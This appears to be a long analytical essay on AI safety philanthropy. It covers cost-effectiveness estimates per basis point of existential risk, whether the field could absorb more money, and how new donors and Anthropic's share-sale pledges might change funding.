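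Other people's figures are mostly higher. On the forum, Zhang put a fair price for a basis point at $100 million to $1 billion, based on gut feeling about the available grants. That is 1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars. Sempere based his estimate on the whole AI safety field, which he guessed had lowered existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. He also guessed that the field had 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and had worked for three to seven years. This gave a price of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million, or 37 basis points per billion dollars. At that median, AI safety would be about 60 times as good as malaria nets, counting only people alive now.

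Cook and Corlouer's model implies an even higher figure. A funder who starts with 10% more money, an extra $400 million, raises the chance that AGI goes well by about 1.5 percentage points, or roughly 375 basis points per billion dollars. Duffy considered even 50 to 150 outside the range that existential risk researchers propose. At 375, $10 billion would lower the risk by about 37 percentage points, which is hard to believe for money that mostly pays for salaries and computing.

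Almost every estimate clears the break-even point of 0.6, most by a lot, which is the best argument that the second condition held. But the estimates come from people who already work on these risks, so they aren't independent tests, and none rests on a measurement. Sempere's result depends heavily on the range he chose for how much good the field had done, and he noted that the true value might be negative. If the field has lowered risk by only a tenth of Sempere's lowest figure, as a sceptic might think, an extra dollar for AI safety could easily have done less good than one for health.

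According to Sempere, Ajeya Cotra mentioned in an interview that Open Philanthropy had estimated the value of saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point of existential risk averted. Sempere thought the figure was meant for comparing existential risk with global development. At that value, AI safety would beat global health if a billion dollars reduced existential risk by more than 0.05 basis points, a twelfth of the break-even point above. But Karnofsky's team set the 2022 funding bar for catastrophic risks from a budget. If the team had compared the two portfolios directly using Cotra's figure, almost any AI grant with a plausible effect would have beaten a health grant.

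Sempere warned against the common mistake of treating such figures as a price worth paying. He had once valued good headphones at $6,000 or more for what they did for his productivity, but he could buy excellent ones for under $500. Similarly, $20 billion for a basis point may be a bargain compared with health charities but a terrible price if other AI grants deliver one for $100 million. An AI grant can therefore be more cost-effective than malaria nets and still deserve a refusal because a better AI grant needs the money.

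### What the other dollar buys

The comparison is much harder for AI safety if the displaced dollar came from animal welfare. Duffy estimated that spending $1,000 on cage-free campaigns does as much good as adding 1,132 years of healthy human life, using Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can feel, or 73 years using much lower estimates. Counting only people alive now, AI safety would need to reduce risk by about 35 basis points per billion dollars to match the first figure and 2.3 to match the second.

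The chance of doing harm can also reverse the ranking. In two of Duffy's scenarios, a project lowers risk by almost the same amount on average, 7.2 and 6.9 basis points per billion dollars. The first project will very probably help. The second will probably do nothing, and if it has an effect, there is a 45% chance that it raises the risk. A donor who especially dislikes making things worse may value the first highly and rate the second below spending nothing. Sempere pointed out that AI safety work has this problem, because people close to the field helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and attention to the dangers of AI may also attract people who want its power.

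Rethink Priorities has since tried to build a general tool for these comparisons, but it described the first version, released in 2023, as inadequate for definitive ones. It then launched a Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and divides them among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks (Rethink Priorities 2026). The fund's model estimates what the next dollar does in each area's fund and how quickly that effect falls as the fund grows, then scores the results under 14 worldviews that differ on risk, animals and the far future. Some of the worldviews ignore the far future entirely. This greatly affects the scores, because any meaningful weight on effects more than 500 years away can make catastrophic risk grants score far above the others, as Rethink Priorities confirmed to a commenter.

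The fund is small and paid out just over $700,000 in its first round, according to Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*. One reader of the announcement worried that half of the research team had been strong advocates of animal welfare and that nobody had a special interest in global health. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of the effort put into setting priorities within effective altruism in 2025 went to comparing specific projects across causes, and its *Frequently asked questions* describes the amount of rigorous research on such comparisons as "very little". Critics and defenders of the caps have therefore had few numbers to work with.

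The value of the displaced health dollar has also fallen. If Coefficient Giving's bar for health grants was about 20 healthy years per $1,000 before it halved the bar in 2026, its weakest health grant now buys about 10. On its own, that would halve the break-even point to about 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. But Coefficient Giving also expects to spend about 2.5 times as much on AI in 2026 as it did in 2025. On Karnofsky's ratio, this would nearly halve the value of the next AI dollar too, leaving the comparison about where it started unless opportunities in AI safety have improved.

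## How much money AI safety groups could take in

Estimates of what an extra dollar for AI safety achieves are only valid if somebody is ready to spend it well. A field's absorptive capacity is how much more money it can spend in a given time before the value of each extra dollar falls sharply. If AI safety had little spare capacity after 2022, a larger budget would mostly have paid for weak projects and higher salaries, and a cap would have done little harm.

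### The reply that good grantees were scarce

Luke Muehlhauser made this reply most directly, about AI policy groups on the political right. In late 2024, forum users complained that Good Ventures would not fund some of this work. Muehlhauser confirmed this, but wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-centre groups to other donors and had spent years looking for more. He said millions of dollars were available, maybe tens of millions, but the team had found only a few opportunities above its bar. He urged anyone who wanted to start or expand such a group to apply.

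In Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter, Berger recalls that a lack of talent and strategic clarity held back its early AI safety grants. He also writes that many of its best grants, across all causes, went to organisations that barely existed until its staff recruited a founder. Those grants were far above the funding bar once there was an organisation to fund, but money alone would not have created one.

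Muehlhauser made the same point about AI in May 2026, in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He listed projects he thought somebody needed to start, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Many of the critical gaps had attracted no good applications, so his team had begun looking for founders itself.

The strongest version of the reply is that even a funder with an unlimited AI budget would have run out of people to fund. There are two good objections to this.

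One objection is that founders respond to what they expect funders to pay for. A commenter told Muehlhauser that his team mostly wasn't meeting the people who could do good work on the political right, and that Good Ventures' reluctance to fund such work discouraged founders from trying. Someone deciding whether to leave a job to start a policy group will probably ask first whether the field's largest donor would ever support it. A shortage of good applications could therefore be a result of scarce funding as well as a reason for it. But this objection doesn't help the case against budget caps much, because the donors' preferences discouraged these founders, not the size of the AI budget.

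The other objection is that good groups say they could use more money. A commenter who sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five that could absorb an extra $10 million: MATS, the AI testing groups METR, Apollo and Palisade, and Tarbell, which trains journalists. Another commenter noted that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all of them, most within the past year.

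Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving rates highly can still have a funding gap:

- It wants money from other donors, which is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear the bar.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and the staff can't recheck every grantee every few months.
- It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant.

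Only the second reason depends on the size of the AI budget, because a larger budget would lower the bar. It is also the hardest for an outsider to check.

### Researchers, mentors, founders and computing power

A research group needs several things before it can use more money, and they take different amounts of time to buy.

The best figures on the supply of new researchers come from MATS. Its first cohort had 5 fellows, and MATS's *Summer 2026* announces a tenth cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest so far. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications fell from 1,184 for the sixth cohort to 878 for the seventh, then rose to 2,210 for the tenth. MATS made about 120 offers for the tenth cohort and so admitted 5.4% of applicants, in the middle of its usual 4 to 7%.

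At least one mentor would have considered about 68 of the roughly 2,000 applicants MATS turned away, so the low admission rate doesn't mean that MATS rejected 2,000 capable people. Mentors rank the applicants they would like to work with, and MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* notes that the size of the cohort limits the number of offers but not the number of rankings. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that mentors ranked 188 people, about 68 of whom got no offer. Admitting those 68 as well would have raised the admission rate to 8.5%.

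The 68 could be too high as a measure of wasted talent, because a mentor may rank someone only as a backup. It could also be too low, because MATS used language models to screen and score applications, so mentors never saw many of the applicants. Of the 188 people ranked, 86 had applied to an earlier cohort. MATS doesn't know whether they had improved since then or whether earlier cohorts had rejected some people who were already good enough.

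A lack of money probably didn't keep the 68 out. For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing. At those rates, 68 more fellows would cost about $2.9 million, plus housing, food and staff. The $2.9 million is under 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026. A shortage of mentors is a likelier explanation, since MATS already had almost as many mentors as fellows.

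Other organisations seem to have the same problem. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who reported that even when an organisation has funding, each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Organisations therefore hire only people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues who have worked with the candidate. Some larger organisations had room to grow, but their own headcount rules prevented it.

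The interviews gathered impressions, mostly about technical research, and MATS has an interest in the subject because it trains people for these jobs. But its conclusion is unfavourable to a programme that mainly produces junior researchers. The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems take over more of it. They said senior engineers already got much more out of AI coding tools, because juniors tended to accept bad code.

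Managers are scarce for a different reason. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd explains that people who want to reduce the risks of AI usually want to do research themselves, not manage other people's. He also sees a shortage of executives who have run a team of 30 or more. Unlike senior safety researchers, people with this experience are common outside the field. A manager needs some familiarity with the research but doesn't have to be a great researcher, so a group with money might fill these posts fairly quickly if it recruited outside the field.

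The field also needs founders. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, 10% of the programme's 527 alumni, or about 50 people, have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. MATS added a track for founders in autumn 2026. Nobody seems to have measured how many more capable founders the field could use, and most claims that they are scarce come from funders and training programmes. Kidd thinks a lot of money is available for new organisations, especially companies that work on security or on interpretability (how AI models function internally).

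Money buys computing power faster than any other part of capacity. MATS gives its fellows more in computing than in stipends. If the $24,000 in computing covers three months, a researcher working at that rate all year would use about $96,000, and 1,000 such researchers would use nearly $100 million. A group can buy more computing without hiring anyone, but the extra is worth little without someone who knows which experiments to run. Computing may become a better substitute for staff if senior researchers can direct AI systems rather than junior staff, as MATS's interviewees expect.

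### The 2025 call for proposals

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical proposals was a partial test of whether good grantees were scarce. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* describes it as partly "an experiment to understand the demand for funding in AI safety research". The call covered 21 research areas, and applicants could ask for anything from credits for using commercial AI models to seed funding for a new organisation. Applications began with an expression of interest of only 300 words, due by mid-April. Open Philanthropy said in *A Call for AI Safety Research* that it could spend well beyond the planned $40 million if the applications were good enough.

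The call was well suited to this question because its budget could change with the quality of the applications. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published how many people applied or how many met its standard for funding. The best available evidence is that its technical team gave $157 million that year, nearly four times the sum planned for the call, though some of those grants were unrelated to the call.

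Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team could have given more. Its late-2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, reports that its three grantmakers had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals because they lacked time to investigate them. The team hoped to reopen its call for proposals because researchers had shown substantial interest throughout the year. Job advertisements tend to exaggerate the need for a new employee, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field had run out of work worth funding, or with Favaloro's earlier surprise at how few excellent grants were ready.

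UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round of the Alignment Project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The programme's staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, which is about 7.5% of all applicants but 59% of the shortlist. The other 41 had passed a first check for feasibility and the team's ability, so they're a better measure of unmet demand than all 740 or so unfunded applicants.

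The successful applicants included economists at Yale and MIT and physicists at Stanford. Established professors like these already have students, colleagues and some computing power, so grants to them don't take up the time of the field's few mentors. A funder that counts only existing AI safety groups will underestimate how much money researchers can use. It is too early to tell whether outsiders' work will be useful for safety.

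The two calls make it hard to believe that technical researchers were scarce from 2025 onward. They are weaker evidence about 2022 to 2024, because far fewer experiments were worth doing before AI models became more capable. They don't apply to policy groups, where the best evidence is still Muehlhauser's years of searching.

### Capacity that earlier grants built

Even if grantees were scarce, their number depends partly on earlier grants. Open Philanthropy's first small grant to MATS, for example, helped create a programme that now trains 120 researchers in a summer. Without such grants, a funder might later find few good applicants and conclude that money wasn't the problem.

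Suppose a field can spend $20 million well this year. Every dollar it spends also raises the amount it can spend well the next year by 50 cents, because some of the money trains researchers and gives managers experience. If C is this year's capacity and S is this year's spending, next year's capacity is

C + 0.5S.

One funder pays for everything the field can use, while another caps its spending at $10 million a year for three years and then lifts the cap. The figures are in millions of dollars.

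| Year | Capacity and spending without a cap | Capacity with the cap | Spending with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 35 | 35 (cap lifted) |
| 5 | 101.3 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

By year 4 the second funder has saved $65 million compared with the first, but the field it funds can use only $35 million. Hiring managers that year would correctly say that people were scarce and money was plentiful, but the cap in years 1 to 3 caused the shortage of people. Both fields now grow by half every year, so the capped one stays about a year and a half behind.

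The result depends on the assumption that each dollar adds 50 cents of capacity. If each dollar added only 10 cents, the field could use $26.6 million in year 4 without a cap and $23 million with one. The cap would then have deprived the field of some grants at the time but done little lasting damage.

Nobody has measured how much money AI safety groups could take in. Open Philanthropy's staff estimated that the supply of work above their funding bar had been growing by around 50% a year, which seems to suggest that more funding produces more good work. But some of that growth came from AI's progress and fame, which would have drawn people into the field whatever philanthropists spent. Berger's account of the early years also suggests that money alone couldn't have sped things up much when nobody was sure which research would help.

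The example also understates how long these effects take. A new fellow may need several years of experience before supervising anyone else, so if a funder refused a training grant in 2022, the field might have one fewer mentor in 2026. Grants also differ in how much capacity they add, with a year of computing adding little and a training programme perhaps adding a great deal.

*We need unhobbled donors*, a 2026 appeal for bolder funders, makes the same argument about the present. It claims that a dollar spent in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot, partly because training programmes can now recruit young people who haven't yet settled on a career. It does not estimate how many recruits would be lost by waiting.

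In his 2026 letter, Berger describes a choice for his staff between giving existing grantees more money and helping to create organisations that will absorb much larger sums in 2027 and 2028. Both take up grantmakers' scarce time. Creating an organisation takes far more work per dollar at first, but Berger thinks it can bring more capacity and impact later. He expects some teams to choose one and some the other.

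A second invented example shows how the choice depends on when transformative AI arrives. A team could place $20 million with existing groups in the first year and increase that amount by 20% a year. Or it could spend most of the first year helping founders start new groups and place only $10 million, then place $32 million in the second year, with the same 20% growth after that. After two years, the first plan has placed $44 million and the second $42 million. After four years, the totals are $107 million and $126 million. If the money does equal good in both plans, a funder who expects transformative AI within two years should back existing groups, and one who expects it later should probably help start new ones.

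*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much money AI safety groups can absorb. In its main scenario, which Chuzeville does not present as a forecast, donors want to give AI safety $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times the 2025 level, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well. Capacity then grows by roughly half each year and catches up with the money in 2033, by which time about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere.

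Chuzeville's 2025 baseline of $220 million looks too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building that year. Muehlhauser expected Coefficient Giving to move around $1 billion of Good Ventures' money to AI in 2026, more than the whole field could use well in 2028 under Chuzeville's model. A narrower definition of AI safety may explain some of the difference, and Coefficient Giving may be making grants that Chuzeville would consider wasteful. Still, the field took in the money at least two years earlier than the model predicted.

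The most important year for this argument against caps is 2023, when Open Philanthropy had just raised its funding bar. The higher bar came from a budget and applied to training programmes as well as research. If it excluded good training grants, some of the shortage of mentors in 2025 and 2026 would be a delayed effect of the budget. The link is weaker for 2024, when Open Philanthropy's own judgement and slow hiring kept spending down, so any resulting lack of mentors would be due to those mistakes instead.

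### Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of people

Refused applications would be the most direct evidence of whether AI safety is short of money or short of people. If it is short of money, a funder refuses applications that it thinks are good enough, whereas if it is short of people, the funder still has money left after funding everything above its bar.

The clearest case is Karnofsky's ranking of recent longtermist grants. He guessed that about 45% of them, by value, fell below the new bar. The recipients had already applied, passed an investigation and received the money, so at the bar of 2021 and early 2022, the field had more grantees in 2023 than Open Philanthropy was willing to fund. The scarcity reply holds only if the old bar was too low, and Karnofsky's own look at the ranking gives that view some support.

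Salaries are harder to interpret. Groups that are short of money pay badly and lose staff to better-paid work, but if the field is short of people, extra money raises pay without adding researchers. If every salary in a field rises by 30% and nobody new joins, the field spends 30% more on salaries with no change in output, so growth in total spending can exaggerate growth in capacity.

Coefficient Giving advertised starting salaries of about $212,000 to $287,000 for senior technical grantmakers, and more for exceptional candidates. Berger was considering higher pay because he was competing with AI companies, and he expected other AI safety groups to raise theirs too. Higher pay may bring in people who would otherwise work on something else. But if it attracts a safety researcher from an AI company, the field loses some useful work there.

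Coefficient Giving often finishes a hiring round with fewer grantmakers than it planned to hire. This suggests a shortage of good candidates, unless the organization is being too choosy or looking in only a few places. When asked about experience, Muehlhauser named four people his team had hired during or soon after university, and another commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford.

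Groups that leave posts open while rejecting hundreds of junior applicants may also lack supervisors, as MATS's interviewees reported. In that case money would help slowly, by paying for years of training, and a group could use little of it right away.

The quality of grants made after a rapid expansion may be the best test, but judging it takes years. If the 200 or so technical grants of 2025 turn out about as useful per dollar as the smaller number made in 2024, AI safety groups could have used much more money in 2024. If they turn out much worse, a shortage of people was the limit. Berger wrote in March 2025 that it remained to be seen how the expansion would play out.

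MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety, compared with 75% of those who graduated before 2026. The second group includes the 2025 graduates, who have had less time to find jobs, which may explain the small drop. If the share kept falling as cohorts grew, that would suggest MATS was training people faster than the field could employ them. Even a steady share would show only that graduates found jobs, not that their research was good.

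Better AI models also make later research look more productive regardless of the researchers' quality, so a simple comparison between years is misleading. A funder could avoid this problem by funding a few randomly chosen applications just below its bar and comparing their results with those of grants just above it from the same year. If the two groups did about equally well, the bar was too high and the field had room for more money.

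## Whether new funders closed the gap

Where Open Philanthropy's budget ruled out a good AI safety grant, the field lost little if another donor funded the same work at about the same time. Other donors put money into AI safety from 2022 on, but until 2025 they probably gave too little to make up for a large shortfall at the biggest funder. The sums have grown a great deal in 2026, but donors have promised far more than they have paid.

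### How one gift changes another

Suppose a research group needs $1 million and Open Philanthropy would have paid all of it. If a new donor gives the group $400,000 and Open Philanthropy cuts its own grant to $600,000, the group has the same budget it would have had without the new donor. The effect on AI safety then depends on where Open Philanthropy spends the $400,000 it saved.

A funder with a fixed AI safety budget will spend the freed money on another AI safety grant, so the field gains the full $400,000. A funder that moves money freely between causes will spend some of it on malaria nets. In the earlier worked example, the funder's best AI budget was 40 units out of 100 when it was the only funder. If other donors add 20, its best AI budget falls to 28, and the field's total rises from 40 to 48. The funder withdraws 12 units, or 60% of what the other donors added. A funder that kept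 to a cap of 20 would withdraw nothing, and the total would rise from 20 to 40.

Outside money is more useful to AI safety when the main funder's cap is binding, because a funder that already wants to give more than its cap allows has no reason to give less when others contribute. Each outside dollar then narrows the gap by a dollar, so how far it closes depends on how much outside money arrives.

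Some gifts can add more than their own value, because each outside dollar lets certain groups accept a matching dollar from Good Ventures. A cap weakens this effect. If Good Ventures' AI budget is fixed, the matching dollar has to come out of another AI safety grant, so the field gains only the outside dollar.

Outside money replaces the least Good Ventures funding in areas that Good Ventures refuses to fund, such as work on digital minds. The same is partly true of policy work. Open Philanthropy wrote that money is less interchangeable there than in direct services, because a group's funding sources affect its influence.

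### The FTX Future Fund

Based on McAleese's estimate for its seven months of activity in 2022, the FTX Future Fund made AI safety grants at a rate of roughly $55 million a year. He counted $46 million from Open Philanthropy in all of 2023. If his estimate is right, AI safety briefly had two donors of similar size, and a cap at one of them would have done much less harm then than it could a year later.

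The creditors of a bankrupt company can try to recover gifts it made before it failed, so even groups that had received their FTX grants risked having to return the money. A group that had hired staff because of a grant could end up worse off than one that had never applied.

The tens of billions of dollars that Open Philanthropy had expected from the Future Fund probably mattered more than the money the fund paid out. A funder that expects a partner to give that much to the same causes has good reason to plan a smaller share of its own money for them. After the Future Fund collapsed in November, the share that had looked sensible in the spring was probably too small, even if Open Philanthropy had judged individual grants correctly. Its later review of the two portfolios accounted for the loss, but it took more than a year.

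Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. In an Associated Press story that KSL carried in November 2026, Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, said effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That lesson was hard to apply in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving still supplied about three-quarters of the money in 2025.

### Smaller donors from 2023 to 2025

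The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to dividing money the way the critics want, at least among its own applicants. Its evaluators estimate how the value of additional money to each group falls as the group receives more, and the fund combines these estimates to decide how much each group gets. The fund has no single cutoff for approval, so a good group may get some money but less than it could use.

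The amount the fund can grant depends on Jaan Tallinn's finances. Tallinn has attributed the limits on its grants partly to cryptocurrency prices and to how easily he can turn his holdings into cash. He has also said that about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear in the fund's public list, so totals based on that list understate his giving.

It isn't clear whether the fund grew or shrank in 2024, the year in which Berger later judged Open Philanthropy's technical spending to have been too slow. In McAleese's figures, the fund's AI safety grants fell by more than half from 2023. But someone who questioned Tallinn about the public list said that the fund's grants for all causes had risen from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn didn't dispute this. The $41 million is about twice McAleese's total for 2024.

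Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, directed more than twice as much money in 2025 as in 2024. It also runs its own funds, including one for digital minds, so it has filled part of the gap that Good Ventures chose to leave.

JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to fill urgent gaps, using money from several donors. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that it was glad AISTOF had been funding technical research independently before Open Philanthropy's own team scaled up. But AISTOF had raised only about $30 million over three years, and it hasn't reported how much it has paid out.

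Open Philanthropy's technical grants grew by $111 million between 2024 and 2025, a generous upper limit on the good technical work it missed in 2024. AISTOF's annual funding would have covered 9% of that. Adding the most that Longview could have directed in 2024 and all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI grants, on McAleese's count, brings the total to about $53 million, just under half. With the higher count of that fund's grants, the total is about $81 million, nearly three-quarters. These donors also paid for policy, training and other causes, so they probably spent much less than these totals on technical research.

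Other donors probably didn't supply most of the money missing in 2024. Open Philanthropy's slow hiring and its doubts about technical research explain that year's shortfall better than the cap does. Outside donors would have had to make up for those mistakes too, and they probably didn't have the money.

### Plans for 2026

Manifund's summer 2026 bulletin lists each funder's AI safety giving in 2025 and its expected giving in 2026. Some of the 2026 figures are the funders' own plans, and others are Manifund's guesses.

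| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | Its own projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Guess: twice the $177M added to its published total by June |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Guess, from $130M in grants so far and a plan to give $1B across all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | Its own plan, from a job advertisement |
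| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | Middle of its planned $20M to $40M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | Rough figure for a new fund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Guess |

On these figures, giving by funders other than Coefficient Giving would rise from $135 million to about $770 million in a year, and Coefficient Giving's share of the total would fall from about 75% to 56%. Two guesses account for $600 million of the $770 million. If Longview moved nothing more after June and the OpenAI Foundation gave half of what Manifund expected, funders other than Coefficient Giving would still give about $470 million, more than three times their 2025 total.

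Oliver Habryka announced Lightcone Commons in 2026 as a quicker version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process, with four rounds a year. Its first donors include Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, so some of its $20 million would probably have gone to similar work anyway.

The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the foundation's work on "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The effects on young people have little to do with catastrophic risk, so AI safety in the sense used here may get much less than $250 million.

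Macroscopic's plan is firmer and more focused on neglected work. Within AI, Macroscopic concentrates on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and AI welfare, which overlaps with the digital minds research that Good Ventures stopped funding. It also gives to animal welfare and makes for-profit investments in its areas of interest.

Older foundations have entered the field with different aims. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) describes Humanity AI, a five-year programme whose backers include the Ford and MacArthur foundations and the Omidyar Network. Its priorities are democracy, education, the humanities, labour and security. If it divided the money evenly among them, security would get about $20 million a year, and only part of that would pay for work on catastrophic risks.

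### Anthropic's share sale

The largest charitable promises come from Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, the offering could value the company at about $1.5 trillion. Nearly all of the $81 billion raised went to Anthropic, while the charitable money is in shares that the company, its founders and its staff hold.

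| Source | Value at $83 a share | What obliges anyone to give | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112B | A public promise | Up to 29% of their shares by mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November 2027 |
| Staff pledges | About $20B | Binding once the shares are in a charitable fund | A small part at once, most from spring 2027 |
| Company match of staff gifts | About $46B | Anthropic's obligation, if staff give | When staff give |
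| Public Benefit Fund | About $70B | Nothing | When Anthropic chooses |

The staff and matching figures are based on estimates by the news site TechCrunch, reported in UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. TechCrunch put the staff pledges at about $23 billion and the match at about $53 billion, assuming a price of about $95 a share. At the offer price, both are worth roughly an eighth less. Every figure in the table changes with the share price, and so does any total.

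Anthropic's firmest commitment is its match of employee donations. The company said in its filing with the US securities regulator that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. It gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving staff and one for each share donated by newer staff. About half of its employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). But the company owes the match only if the employee completes the gift.

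Staff can give through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that pay out on the donor's recommendation. Under American law, donors can't take back shares they have put in such a fund, so the money has to go to charity eventually. But the law sets no deadline for each account to pay a working charity, so the shares could sit there for decades.

The founders have promised much more, but press accounts of their pledge don't indicate any contract that would force them to keep it or any date by which they must give. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they can transfer up to 29% of their holdings once the company has reported its results for the first quarter of 2027, or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. If 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion, the whole is worth $140 billion, so they could give away at most about $41 billion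 before the remaining restrictions end.

Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they need trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days before a sale. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. According to one account based partly on private information, staff's donor-advised funds held only about $250 million in cash before the listing.

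Anthropic has the most freedom over the Public Benefit Fund, to which it committed 5% of its shares in October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value. The plan still needed stockholders' approval when Anthropic announced it, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

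Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, pointed out in Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that a company like the Public Benefit Fund doesn't have to give anything away, and that Anthropic could take all the money back. By contrast, American law requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets each year. For a foundation with $70 billion, that would be $3.5 billion a year, several times what all the philanthropists in the 2025 count gave AI safety.

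Little of the Anthropic money is earmarked for AI safety. The company's first announced commitment connected to the fund was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. One co-founder planned to give to a US government programme of savings accounts for children. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the staff's money will go to AI safety research and groups linked to effective altruism, but the donors can change their minds.

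The staff pledges and the match total about $66 billion, but how much AI safety receives each year depends on what share donors give to it and how quickly. If they give 10% over ten years, the field gets about $660 million a year, two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026. If they give 2% over 20 years, it gets about $66 million a year, roughly what Longview directed in 2025. Either is plausible. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had managed to give away their fortunes, although he expects donors from AI companies to feel more urgency.

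Some of this money may pass through Coefficient Giving, the funder whose caps started the argument. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Coefficient Giving reorganised in 2025 into separate funds that outside donors can join, including one for AI safety. Donors to that fund have chosen the cause, and Good Ventures can't redirect their gifts to fit its own view of how to divide money between worldviews. But Good Ventures could give the fund less as others give more, and outside gifts would then replace part of its contribution. Berger said in July 2026 that he didn't expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" among the new donors.

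### Paying for work that criticises AI companies

AI companies and their staff may be poor funders of people whose job is to criticise them. A grantee may soften a report to protect its next grant, even if the funder never asks it to. Outsiders may also discount a finding that a company is safe if the company or its staff paid for the research. A company may refuse to fund anyone who wants it to stop training its next model.

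The objection applies most strongly to the Public Benefit Fund, because Anthropic owns it and will decide where its money goes. Anthropic has also barred the fund from using its shares for lobbying or political giving. This may reassure people who worry about a company buying influence, but it also excludes lobbying groups, which already struggle to get money from Open Philanthropy.

Anthropic pays for some policy work directly. It has donated to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for transparency rules for AI companies and against overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Anthropic argued that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. The donation is some evidence that Anthropic will fund its own regulation, but a company can easily support rules that it already meets and that also bind its competitors. Funding a campaign to slow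 Anthropic down while its rivals weren't slowing would be stronger evidence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi concludes that the company won't slow development on its own and that its filing plays down the dangers of AI.

Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in independent evaluation of advanced AI. This is not philanthropic funding, but it could pay for work that charities now do, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. However, an evaluator that depends on the company it evaluates has a reason to judge it leniently, so philanthropists may still need to pay for separate tests.

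This criticism applies less to staff gifts, because employees choose the recipients themselves and Anthropic has no say over money in a donor-advised fund. But employees still have reasons to protect the company. Many will own its shares for years, and Zvi explains that staff who pledge shares to charity get votes on certain special matters, roughly in proportion to what they pledged.

The older AI safety money is also tied to Anthropic. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in the company, and Bankman-Fried put in $500 million through FTX. A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna has said that the couple moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so they would not profit from it personally. This removes a personal financial motive, but the non-profit will still have less to give if Anthropic's shares fall.

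Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. A critic told him that investing in a company makes it socially harder to speak out against it later. Tallinn agreed that appearing to approve of Anthropic had given him pause, but thought the company would have raised the money without him. His record counts against the strongest form of this objection. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's stated priorities include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, committees that could veto dangerous projects, and off-switches, all of which would restrict companies he has invested in.

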